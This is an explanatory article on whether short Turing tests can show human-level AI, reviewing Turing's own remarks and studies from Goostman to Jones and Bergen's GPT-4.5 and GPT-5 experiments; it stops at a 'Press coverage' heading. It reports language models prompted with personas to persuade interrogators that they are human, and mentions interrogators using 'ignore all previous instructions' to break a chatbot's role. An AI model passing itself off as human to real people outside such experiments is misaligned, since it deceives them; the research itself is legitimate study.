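# Are five-minute Turing tests too short to show human-level AI?

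## Where does the five-minute limit come from?

In a Turing test, a person exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to tell which of them is a machine. Since 2023, several studies have reported that people who chatted for a few minutes with a language model, a program that learns to write from very large amounts of text, could not reliably tell it from a person, and many news outlets announced that AI had passed the test. Critics reply that a few minutes of chat with untrained people cannot show human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of intellectual work. Much of the dispute is about the figure of five minutes, which the British mathematician Alan Turing mentioned once, in 1950.

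### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to argue about, and replaced it with a game. The first version has three people. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, both out of sight, and must decide which is which. Their answers are typewritten so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. Later in the paper, he also replaces the woman with a man, and the game becomes the familiar one of machine against human.

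Turing called the hidden players witnesses, and recent experimenters have kept the word. The interrogator may ask them about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include an addition sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet.

This is a three-party test, because the interrogator talks to a human and a machine at the same time. The usual score is the win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. A win rate of 40% therefore means that interrogators were right 60% of the time. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is human or machine. Turing also described this form, remarking that oral examiners already play the game with one player left out to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it like a parrot. The score in a two-party test is the pass rate, the share of games in which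 interrogators call a witness human. A machine's pass rate means little unless it is compared with that of real people, since a suspicious interrogator can call everybody a machine.

Researchers disagree about whether the two-party or the three-party form is harder for the machine. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, consider the three-party form harder, because the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is human. The philosopher Jack Copeland, editor of Turing's writings in *The Essential Turing* (2004), thinks the two-party form is biased against the machine, because judges determined not to be fooled start to call people machines. At one contest in January 2000, judges mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. The two views are compatible if the bias depends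 on what interrogators expect of a chatbot, and those expectations have changed a lot since 2000.

### The forecast of 1950

Turing gives the rules of the game in the first two pages of his paper and sets no time limit. He mentions five minutes eight pages later, on page 442, when he explains "my own beliefs in the matter" before answering objections. He predicts that in about fifty years computers will play so well that the average interrogator "will not have more than 70 per cent. chance" of identifying the players correctly "after five minutes of questioning".

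Turing mentions five minutes as part of a prediction, not as a rule of the test. The sentence opens with "I believe" and includes a guess at how much memory the computers would have, about a thousand million binary digits (some 125 megabytes). A few lines later, Turing defends publishing conjectures as long as they are kept apart from proved facts. Near the end of the paper, he admits that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described".

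That last remark gives some support to people who treat five minutes as part of the test, since an experiment to check the forecast would have to use the forecast's time limit. Jones and Bergen write that Turing "suggests a length of 5 minutes for the test". Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), who ran the game without a time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, write in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that he "never specified any duration". Temtsin and colleagues are right about the rules, but five minutes is the only length that Turing attached to the questioning, and Jones and Bergen claim only that he "suggests" it. Turing expected machines to do fairly well in five-minute tests by the year 2000, but nothing in his paper implies that doing fairly well at that length would settle the matter.

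### Three standards for passing

Turing wrote that experimenters could use a number of interrogators, with "statistics compiled to show how often the right identification was given". He didn't specify a passing score, and later writers have used three different passing scores.

1. The interrogator errs at least 30% of the time. This is the forecast turned round: if at most 70% of verdicts are right, at least 30% are wrong.
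2. The interrogator does no better than guessing, which in a three-party test means a win rate of about 50% or more.
3. The interrogator errs as often as when a man imitates a woman.

Suppose interrogators pick a machine as the human in 35 of 100 three-party games. The machine meets the 30% threshold but fails the guessing standard, because the interrogators were right 65 times. People tossing coins would do that well in only about two of every thousand such experiments.

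Whether a score rules out guessing depends on the number of games. If the machine had won 7 games out of 20, also 35%, a statistician could not have ruled out guessing, because interrogators tossing coins would produce a score that low about 13% of the time. A small or careless study therefore makes the guessing standard easier to meet. Jones and Bergen guard against this by including ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If interrogators cannot spot even ELIZA, a score near 50% reflects the interrogators much more than the machine.

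Whether the 35% machine passes by comparison with the man–woman game depends on how well men play it. Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 such games, and the interrogators identified the man and the woman correctly in 16 of them, or 43%. The men therefore fooled them 57% of the time, and a machine at 35% would fall well short. If the men had fooled only a quarter of the interrogators, the same machine would have passed. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the interrogators' accuracy is wide, from 28% to 59%. It includes 50%, so the results don't distinguish the interrogators' accuracy from guessing.

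The comparison with the man–woman game is Copeland's reading of Turing. In his introduction to the 1950 paper, he argues that the game "forms part of the protocol for scoring the test", citing Turing's question whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often in both games. His reading has some support, because Turing's statement of the rules gives no other yardstick. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, however, considers the man–woman game a red herring. Copeland and the Temtsin group belong to the same university, so their agreement is not independent.

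### What Turing said on the radio

In January 1952 the BBC broadcast a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. According to the transcript in *The Essential Turing*, Turing now described a two-party test. A jury questions a hidden witness, and this is repeated a number of times, sometimes with a real man as the witness. The machine passes if it fools "a considerable proportion" of the jury. Turing didn't specify a percentage or how long the questioning should last.

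Turing did say that the jury "should not be expert about machines", and in 1950 he had written of an "average" interrogator. Recent studies therefore followed him in using lay interrogators, people with no special training in AI or in detecting machines. Critics who think this asks too little are objecting to Turing's test rather than to the experimenters.

Newman said he would like to attend the match and perhaps make up some of the questions. He added that it would surely be a long time off "if the machine is to stand any chance with no questions barred?" Turing answered, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

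Turing's 1950 prediction was for about the year 2000, and his 1952 prediction was for 2052 at the earliest. Diane Proudfoot, a member of the Temtsin group, takes the later one as decisive. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, she calls it a myth that he expected a machine to pass around the turn of the century. Copeland reconciles the dates by supposing that the second prediction concerns a more substantial kind of success. He restates it as a prediction that jurors will not, before 2052, err as often with a computer as they do with a man who imitates a woman. On this reading, a machine could fool 30% of average interrogators for five minutes in 2000 and still be half a century away from passing.

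This explanation works, but neither speaker mentioned the man–woman game, and Newman asked when a machine would stand "any chance", which sounds easier than passing. The phrase "no questions barred" cannot explain the whole difference either, since the 1950 rules barred hardly any. A simpler explanation is that the time limit and the interrogator were different. The 1950 forecast concerned an average interrogator with five minutes. Newman set no time limit and proposed to write questions himself, and he had started the computer project at Manchester, so he was the sort of expert Turing wanted off the jury. Turing may also have grown more cautious in two years. He is unlikely to have misspoken, because, as Proudfoot notes, the four men read from prepared scripts. Unless he had changed his mind, he expected a machine to get through five minutes with an average interrogator decades before it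 could handle open-ended questioning.

### From forecast to rule

The businessman Hugh Loebner founded the Loebner Prize, a public Turing test contest held every year from 1991 to 2019. Temtsin and colleagues report that its rounds varied over the years from 5 to 25 minutes. To win the $25,000 silver medal, a program had to fool half the judges, rather than 30%, and none did. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee for three years, calls the contest's format "a truncated, dumbed down version" of the test in his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008).

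The five minutes and the 30% became a single pass mark on 7 June 2014, when the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London to mark sixty years since Turing's death. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 10 of the 30 judges (33%) that it was human in five-minute conversations, one judge more than the pass mark required (Slate, 2014). In a press release quoted in *About That Turing Test Win* (Weaver, 2014), the university declared that a computer had passed the test "for the very first time". The same chatbot had persuaded 29% of the judges at another contest two years earlier, and the claim of a first pass implies that this result had not counted as a pass.

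Kevin Warwick, the Reading professor behind the event, stressed that "the conversations were unrestricted" in a statement that Kurzweil (2014) reproduces in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*. He meant that the topics were unrestricted, but the conversations still had a time limit. That limit was largely absent from the headlines that Techdirt collected in *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test*, such as the Washington Post's "A computer just passed the Turing Test in landmark trial".

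Critics objected within days. In HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, Copeland accused the organisers of mistaking Turing's prediction about the year 2000 for a definition of passing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the same point in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"*, and added that Turing clearly had better conversation in mind. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness defends a line of a sonnet and explains why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, even though Christmas is a winter's day. Goostman also failed by the guessing standard, since two in three judges were not fooled.

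Stuart Shieber, another computer scientist, criticized the forecast itself in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014). He argued that a limited conversation of five minutes is "a test much simpler than the Test", and that one could say ELIZA had met it decades before. That may overstate ELIZA's performance, since Jones and Bergen later measured its win rate at 23%. But a program called PC Therapist fooled five of ten judges in 1991, so by the Reading rule the first pass came 23 years before Shieber wrote.

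The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wanted a far longer test. He wrote in *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* that a machine would need a lifelong verbal capacity that nobody could tell from a real pen-pal's. He cited Turing's remark that a Gallup poll would be an absurd way to decide whether machines think. But Turing was mocking the idea of settling the meaning of a word by survey, and he was happy to compile statistics on the game. His remark therefore gives little support to Harnad's demand for a lifelong test, which needs its own justification.

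Critics also objected to the machine's disguise as a foreign child, since judges forgive mistakes from a child that they would not forgive from an adult native speaker. Turing would have allowed the disguise, since in 1952 he said the machine could use "all sorts of tricks", including spelling mistakes. But it suggests that a machine may not need much to reach 30% when each judge has only five minutes and can attribute its mistakes to age or language.

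The researchers who began testing language models in 2023 dropped the 30% threshold but kept the short time limit. Jones and Bergen pass a model only if judges do no better than guessing, yet they count five minutes as part of "the standard or original Turing test". The online game "Human or Not?" gave players two minutes.

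## What did the short tests do, and what did they find?

### "Human or Not?"

The Israeli company AI21 Labs put "Human or Not?" online in the spring of 2023. It was a two-party test in the form of a game. A player chatted for two minutes with either another player or a language model, and then guessed which it was. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that more than 1.5 million people played in the first month and made over 10 million guesses. The two sides took turns and had 20 seconds to write each message, which could have at most 100 characters, so each side usually sent four or five messages.

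The bots ran on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and AI21's own Jurassic-2. Each had a persona prompt, which told the model to play a human character with a particular writing style. One character was Maria, a 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who never uses capitals, makes spelling mistakes, refuses to answer factual questions and is bad at maths. Some bots left the chat if the other participant was offensive.

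Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games, in 60% of games against bots and in 73% of games against humans. Jannai and colleagues write that the 68% echoes the 70% in Turing's forecast, though they point out that he assumed five minutes rather than two. The two figures measure different things, because Turing's forecast covered only games with a machine in them, where every wrong verdict is a success for the machine. The three AI21 percentages imply that only about four games in ten involved a bot. In the other six, two people were talking to each other, and a wrong guess meant that a player had taken a person for a machine. The overall figure also depends on how often AI21 matched players with bots. If only one game in five had involved a bot, the same players and bots would have produced an overall figure of just over 70%.

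The relevant figure for the forecast is the 60%, which means the bots passed 40% of the time. That is above the 30% threshold, after only two minutes. The bots didn't meet the guessing standard, because luck cannot explain 60% correct guesses over millions of games, and their pass rate was far below the 73% for real people.

Even the 60% is hard to interpret, because every player was both interrogator and witness, and nobody had to act like themselves. Some players pretended to be bots, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in messages written by humans. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, the partners of people who used such phrases still judged them human 75% of the time, slightly more often than average. The pretense may have disguised bots better than it disguised humans, because when a bot wrote something that made no sense, players often concluded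 that it was a human pretending to be a bot.

### Two-party tests with five minutes

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, thought two minutes was too short for complex questions. They also objected that AI21 had not included a weak chatbot for comparison, so nobody could tell how many players weren't paying attention. In their own experiments, they allowed five minutes, gave the interrogator and the witness separate roles, and included ELIZA as the weak chatbot.

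Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, recruited volunteers through social media to play on a public website. They tried 45 combinations of model, prompt and settings, and their software assigned more games to the combinations that were doing well. After exclusions, they had 4,730 games. The best combination was GPT-4 with a prompt called Dragon, which passed in 49.7% of its 855 games. Human witnesses passed in 66% of their games, ELIZA in 22%, and the older GPT-3.5, with its best prompt, in 20%.

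The Dragon prompt described someone young and "kind of sassy" who types in lowercase, spells badly, swears now and then, knows little and is bad at maths. The choice of prompt mattered a great deal. With other prompts GPT-4's pass rate fell as low as 6%, although that figure comes from only 18 games. With one of the prompts that AI21 had published, GPT-4 passed in 21% of games, about half the rate of the bots in AI21's own game. The three extra minutes may not explain this difference, because only 43 games used that prompt, AI21 had used many different prompts, and the volunteers on a Turing test website were probably keener than the average player of "Human or Not?".

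The best result from 45 combinations will reflect some luck as well as skill, so Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, tested a lightly edited Dragon prompt on new people. They recruited 500 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played one game, which gave about 100 games for each kind of witness. GPT-4 passed in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and humans in 67%.

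Jones and Bergen count this as a pass for GPT-4, because 54% is statistically indistinguishable from 50% and the interrogators did catch ELIZA. But interrogators who were only guessing would have called GPT-4 human as often as they called people human, and these interrogators called people human 67% of the time, 13 points more often. If there were no true difference, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in fifty such experiments. If half the witnesses had been GPT-4 and half had been people, interrogators judging at these rates would have been right about 46% of the machines and 67% of the people, or 56% to 57% of all witnesses. They could therefore tell the two apart, though only slightly better than chance. GPT-4's score alone doesn't show this, because the interrogators tended to call both human.

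The same experiment did not distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 was much more capable and Jones and Bergen had predicted a difference. A hundred games per model is too few to detect a small difference. The prompt may also have hidden a larger one, since a model playing someone ignorant and bad at maths has little chance to show its knowledge or mathematical ability.

Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) published the study under the same title and added a replication on undergraduates. They gave the same prompt to GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, which passed in 77% of games, compared with 71% for humans, so the previous year's shortfall against humans had disappeared. Even so, their claim became more cautious. The 2024 preprint called the results the first robust demonstration of a machine passing a two-party test, and the published abstract adds "on some interpretations". This caution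 is only partly warranted for GPT-4o, because it scored at least as well as humans. But the students judged both GPT-4o and real people to be human in over 70% of games, which also shows how readily they said "human".

In a three-party test, interrogators cannot call both witnesses human.

### The three-party test

Jones and Bergen posted their three-party study as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates, who received course credit, and 158 paid participants from Prolific. The interrogator had up to five minutes to question a human and a machine, shown side by side on a split screen. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

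The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Both were among the strongest chat models of early 2025, though newer models are now stronger. Each took the test with and without a persona prompt. The table gives the win rates.

| Machine witness | Students | Paid participants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
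| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona this time was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Models without it still received the rules of the game, recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell by half, to a level not significantly better than ELIZA's in either group. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less good at working out what that requires.

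GPT-4o fell from 77% among the students in the two-party replication, where it had a persona, to 21% here, where it had none. The prompt probably also explains much of this drop. The format changed too, so these two results cannot show how much each change contributed, but GPT-4.5 dropped 37 points when only the prompt changed.

Jones and Bergen don't think that needing a prompt undermines the result, since ELIZA also runs on instructions that a person wrote. They concede that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. The witnesses were ordinary participants with no coaching, while the persona prompt had done best in an exploratory comparison of five prompts and seven models.

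The experiment included ELIZA to check whether interrogators were choosing at random. They picked the human over ELIZA 77% of the time, so most of them were paying attention and had enough information to identify a weak machine. That doesn't show they would have caught a good imitation with a few small flaws. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI, so not every vote for it was careless.

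GPT-4.5's 73% is stronger evidence than a tie, because random clicking doesn't favour the machine. It won 185 of 254 games, and coin tosses would give it that many wins less than once in a billion such experiments. The interrogators must have noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and the humans and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The two were therefore not strictly indistinguishable, since an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time.

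LLaMa's result is weaker and depends more on the ELIZA check. It clearly beat the humans among paid participants, but among students it won 49 of 108 games. That score is consistent with a true win rate of about 36% to 55%, so the students may have been modestly able to spot it. Students did better than paid participants against all six machines. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could use what they had in common with the human witness, such as current slang or the lunch spots on campus.

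### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the three-party games, asking what the witness did for a living or had been doing that day. In half the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, compared with 23% among the 2023 volunteers and 13% among the 2024 paid participants. The addition sum and the chess problem among Turing's sample questions would count as tests of knowledge or reasoning.

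A language model with a persona can make small talk easily, because it can invent a job or what it did that afternoon as easily as a person can recall them. The most accurate interrogators in the three-party study typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a common trick for making a chatbot drop its role. Few people tried either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, although in 2024 interrogators who asked about human experiences had been right 75% of the time. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that these are correlations. The people who thought of the odd questions may have been better interrogators anyway.

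Of the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts, the largest group, 27%, concerned style, such as a typo, and another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation. Some interrogators wrote only that they could "just tell". Those who chose a witness as the human because it lacked some piece of knowledge tended to be right, which made ignorance one of the better clues.

### How much the interrogators read

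Five minutes was an upper limit, and many conversations ended sooner. In the 2023 study, 32% of games lasted less than two minutes. Three-party games lasted a median of 4.2 minutes, with a median of eight messages per conversation. Jones and Bergen later ran a 15-minute version with a median of 22 messages per conversation, or 44 per game. They describe this as nearly three times as many as before, which is true only if the earlier figure of eight is also per conversation.

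The interrogator and the witness took turns, so in a typical game the machine sent about four messages. The persona prompt included an instruction to keep most replies under five words, and the 2024 prompt had included a similar one to keep most messages below 30 characters. Four replies of five words make twenty words, so an interrogator could reach a verdict after reading little more than twenty words from the machine. This is an estimate, and some games had much more text, since the software accepted up to 300 characters per message and a model's replies could be longer than the prompt specified. In "Human or Not?", five messages of up to 100 characters make at most 500 characters, or about eighty words, and players with 20 seconds to type probably often wrote less.

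Interrogators exchanged so little text in four minutes partly because they were writing to two witnesses at once. The software also delayed the machine's replies to imitate human typing. In the 2024 study, the delay was about 0.3 seconds per character, so a 30-character reply took about nine seconds, plus a pause for reading and thinking.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tests how well language models can judge the same three-party transcripts. It excludes the many shorter conversations to ensure "sufficient conversational depth", which leaves 557 pairs.

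Twenty words can reveal a lot if the questions are pointed. In Turing's example dialogue about a sonnet, the witness also gives just four replies, totaling about forty words. But each reply answers a challenge to the previous one, and a witness who didn't understand the poem would have struggled by the second. Four short replies about somebody's job and evening plans don't test the machine's understanding in this way.

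## Do longer conversations or better interrogators change the result?

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that four or five messages from each side cannot expose a machine's weaknesses in long-term coherence or abstract reasoning, and that lay interrogators don't know what to ask. They call for longer conversations with experienced people or experts as interrogators. Extra time is of little use to someone who spends it on small talk, and an expert needs time to follow up an odd answer. Jones and Bergen partly agree, writing that tests of an hour or more might be harder to pass and that specialists in AI or psychology might succeed where their own participants failed.

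### How much could extra exchanges help?

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the possible effect. Suppose the interrogator in a three-party test marks each reply for how human it seems. The marks vary a lot from one reply to the next, but the human witness's marks are higher on average by 0.2 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). At the end, the interrogator adds up the marks and picks the witness with the higher total as the human.

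After n exchanges with each witness, the human leads by 0.2n on average. The random variation in the gap between the two totals has a standard deviation of √(2n), which grows more slowly than the lead. The interrogator's accuracy is therefore

Φ(0.2n / √(2n)) = Φ(0.2√n / √2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function: Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. This gives an accuracy of about 61% after 4 exchanges, 71% after 16 and 87% after 64. Four exchanges is roughly what interrogators had with each witness in a typical five-minute game, so a machine with a small but real flaw could come close to passing at that length and fail badly in a longer test.

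The model treats every reply as independent evidence, but replies in a real conversation are related. A fifth reply in lowercase adds little to the first four, which makes extra time less valuable than the model implies. However, an interrogator needs at least two answers to catch a witness in a contradiction, which makes extra time more valuable.

Replies that contain no useful evidence can lower interrogators' accuracy only to 50%, so a lack of evidence cannot explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate. That rate requires evidence that misled the interrogators, such as slang that they took for a sign of a person. Rahimov and colleagues reject this possibility. Discussing GPT-4's 54% pass rate in the earlier two-party test, they argue that no machine should ever outperform humans, and that accuracy below 50% shows that "the experiment was not performed correctly". But people can hold mistaken ideas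 about how machines write, and a well-run experiment will reveal those mistakes.

Misleading evidence should also accumulate. If the interrogators had kept making the same mistake at the same rate, longer games would have given GPT-4.5 an even higher win rate. More time helps the interrogator only if later replies contain better evidence than early ones, or if the interrogator learns to interpret the replies differently.

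### Tests that caught the machine

The critics' most striking result comes from an experiment at the University of Canterbury, where games had no time limit and lasted a median of 12 minutes. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, in 36 of 37 games. Even allowing for the small number of games, their true accuracy was probably above 85%.

Rahimov and colleagues attribute this success to the longer conversations. The Canterbury data neither establish nor rule out that explanation. The researchers found no significant effect of duration on accuracy, but with only one wrong verdict against the machine, there was almost no variation in accuracy for duration to explain.

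The instructions to the model may matter more. The Canterbury prompt asked for formal language, whereas the persona prompts that did well in San Diego asked for slang or careless typing. Formal language can reveal a model within its first few replies. In the five-minute tests, GPT-4o without a persona won only 21% of its games, so interrogators can also identify a model in a short test when it doesn't sound like an ordinary person. The win rate at Canterbury was even lower, at 3%. The extra time could explain some of that difference, but so could the formal style, the older model or more careful interrogators.

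Restrepo Echavarría's *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (2025) has a similar result from a smaller experiment. As Rahimov and colleagues describe it, interrogators used WhatsApp for about seven minutes per session and identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten sessions. Interrogators guessing at random would do that well only about 1% of the time. But ten sessions are too few to estimate accuracy precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. Because seven minutes is not much longer than five, the extra time is also unlikely to explain most of the interrogators' success.

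Rahimov and colleagues compared two versions of the test, using paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the simple version, a participant chatted for two minutes with a single witness, which was always a machine, and earned 50 cents whatever the verdict. In the enhanced version, the interrogator had five minutes to chat with a human and a machine in separate windows. A quiz removed people who hadn't followed the instructions. The interrogator and the human witness each earned another 50 cents if the interrogator answered correctly, so the witness had a reason to help, like the woman in Turing's original game.

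In one study, an off-the-shelf language model could pass the simple version of the test but failed the enhanced one. The two versions differed in time limit, format, screening and pay, so nobody can tell which change made the difference. The simple version also had no human witnesses for comparison.

The enhanced version was no longer than the San Diego tests, but its conversations had 14 messages, compared with a median of 8 in San Diego. People with an incentive to try can evidently ask much more in five minutes. This weakens the objection to the time limit and strengthens the objection to the interrogators, or at least to how little incentive the experimenters gave them.

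### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen tested the effect of time more directly. They recruited 205 new participants through Prolific and ran 396 three-party games of 15 minutes, which nobody could end early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. The table compares the machines' win rates with those from the five-minute games on Prolific.

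| Machine witness | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 76% (111 of 147) | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | not tested | 59% (89 of 150) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% (84 of 151) |
| ELIZA | 27% (20 of 73) | 17% (16 of 95) |

GPT-5 and LLaMa both met the guessing standard, while interrogators correctly identified ELIZA as the machine in 83% of games. Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure did not produce their original findings. Tripling the five-minute limit did not push the two models' win rates clearly below 50%, as it should have if the short limit were the only thing keeping interrogators from identifying them.

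The extra time may still have helped the interrogators. The fall from GPT-4.5's 76% to GPT-5's 59% is too large to attribute to chance, but the change of model could explain all of it, since a newer model is not necessarily a better mimic. LLaMa gives a closer comparison because the model and persona prompt stayed the same, and its win rate fell by nine points. If time made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in about 11% of such experiments, so the fall is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The data are compatible with anything from a two-point rise to a 20-point fall.

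ELIZA also took both tests, and its win rate fell by nearly 11 points, which on its own could be chance too. Together, the two machines did about ten points worse in the longer games, and chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the interrogators improved, but it combines two results after the fact, and the two groups of participants played at different times, so the second group may have known chatbots better.

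The experiment was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The median conversation grew from 4 exchanges to 11, which in the illustrative model would raise accuracy from 61% to 68%. With about 150 games at each length, researchers would miss a true seven-point change about three times in four.

LLaMa's result does count against the possibility that interrogators keep making the same mistake for as long as they talk. At five minutes, they were right only 35% of the time against LLaMa. If every further exchange had misled them equally, LLaMa's win rate under the model would have been about 73% after 11 exchanges, but it was 56%. The misleading impression seems to have faded with time, or at least stopped growing, although the interrogators still did not pick the human reliably.

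Comparing longer and shorter games within each experiment is less informative. In the five-minute tests, interrogators were more accurate in longer games against LLaMa but less accurate in longer games against ELIZA. They could stop whenever they liked, so those who spotted ELIZA at once probably stopped early, while those who were unsure kept playing. In the 15-minute games, where nobody could stop early, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than those who exchanged fewer.

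*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), first circulated as *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, reports a live three-party test in which 28 people took part in 188 trials against a version of LLaMa-3 without its safety restrictions. Judges made mistakes, but their accuracy rose with the number of exchanges, in conversations of up to eight exchanges.

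Their first live test produced perfect accuracy against the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, but it included only ten conversations, averaging 2.5 exchanges each. In three of them, the human pretended to be a machine and the model was instructed to present itself as an AI. The model's safety training could also lead it to admit that it was an AI. Perfect accuracy after so few exchanges is therefore better evidence that the model was poorly disguised than that the interrogators were skilled.

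### Who makes a good interrogator?

In the five-minute three-party study, students identified the human in 61% of games across all six machines, while paid participants did so in 47%. This 14-point gap is far larger than chance would produce over a thousand games. The choice of interrogator can therefore matter at least as much as the extra ten minutes seem to have done.

A shared background with the human witnesses is a likelier explanation for the students' lead than better questions. The students did ask more about logic and mathematics, while the paid participants asked more about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But students were more accurate than paid participants who used the same type of question, for all but one of the types that Jones and Bergen compared. An expert in AI would not have the advantage of a shared background with a stranger.

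The evidence is mixed on whether knowing about AI helps interrogators. In the 2023 two-party test, volunteers who knew more about language models were better at detecting them. In the 2025 three-party study, Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of such knowledge, or of how often people used chatbots, and the 15-minute study found none either. The 2023 test had more than four times as many games, so it could detect smaller effects. It also included many weak combinations of model and prompt, and a little knowledge might help more against those. By 2025, the models' writing may have stopped matching what informed people expected of a chatbot.

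None of these studies recruited experts. The participants were ordinary people who rated their own knowledge, and a psychology student who uses a chatbot every day may know little about how to expose one. A test with specialists would be harder to pass than Turing's, but it would answer the critics' question directly.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to such a test. They gave 33 AI experts the same language tasks as their other judges, which were to decide whether a caption, a word association or each speaker in a conversation came from a human or a machine. The experts were better than the other judges at recognising machine-written answers and about equally good at recognising human ones. If they had merely been more suspicious, they would have mistaken more humans for machines, so their advantage looks like real skill. But the judges of conversations only read finished transcripts, so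 the experts could not ask questions that might have revealed more.

The ordinary judges recognised human speakers in these transcripts 66% of the time and machine speakers 47% of the time, an average of 57%. Longer transcripts helped only slightly. Many of the conversations came from models that are now very old, such as GPT-3 and BlenderBot 3.

Simple computer programs did better than the human judges, who could read whole conversations. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories, to tell whether a single sentence came from a human or a machine. It was right about 65% of the human sentences and 67% of the machine ones. The sentences therefore contained evidence that most people overlooked, which supports the complaint that lay interrogators don't know what to look for.

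The classifier's advantage came largely from training on many sentences by the same machines it was later tested on. When Zhang and colleagues gave it only 16 examples, it performed about as well as people who had received feedback on the same number. When they tested it on machines it had not trained on, it did slightly worse than people. An interrogator who studied many transcripts from one model might improve in the same way, but in these experiments a short course of feedback made people only marginally better, by an amount that could be due to chance.

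### Two-hour interviews

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $10,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules call for far longer conversations than any of these experiments. Three judges each hold a two-hour online interview with the computer and with each of three human witnesses, for a total of 24 hours of questioning.

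To win the bet for Kurzweil, the computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four witnesses by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the three people. The second condition prevents a machine from passing just because the judges call everyone human.

At the pace of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, a two-hour interview would contain about 88 exchanges. In the illustrative model, a judge comparing the computer with one of the humans would then be right about 91% of the time, compared with 61% after four exchanges. Two hours would also give the judge time to return to earlier answers and set problems that take a while to solve.

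But three judges are very few. If each judge independently had only a 30% chance of mistaking a computer for a human, the computer would still convince two or more of them about one time in five. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely, but a single contest on these terms would tell us much more about each conversation than about how often the machine could repeat its success.

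## How were the results reported, and do they show human-level AI?

### Press coverage

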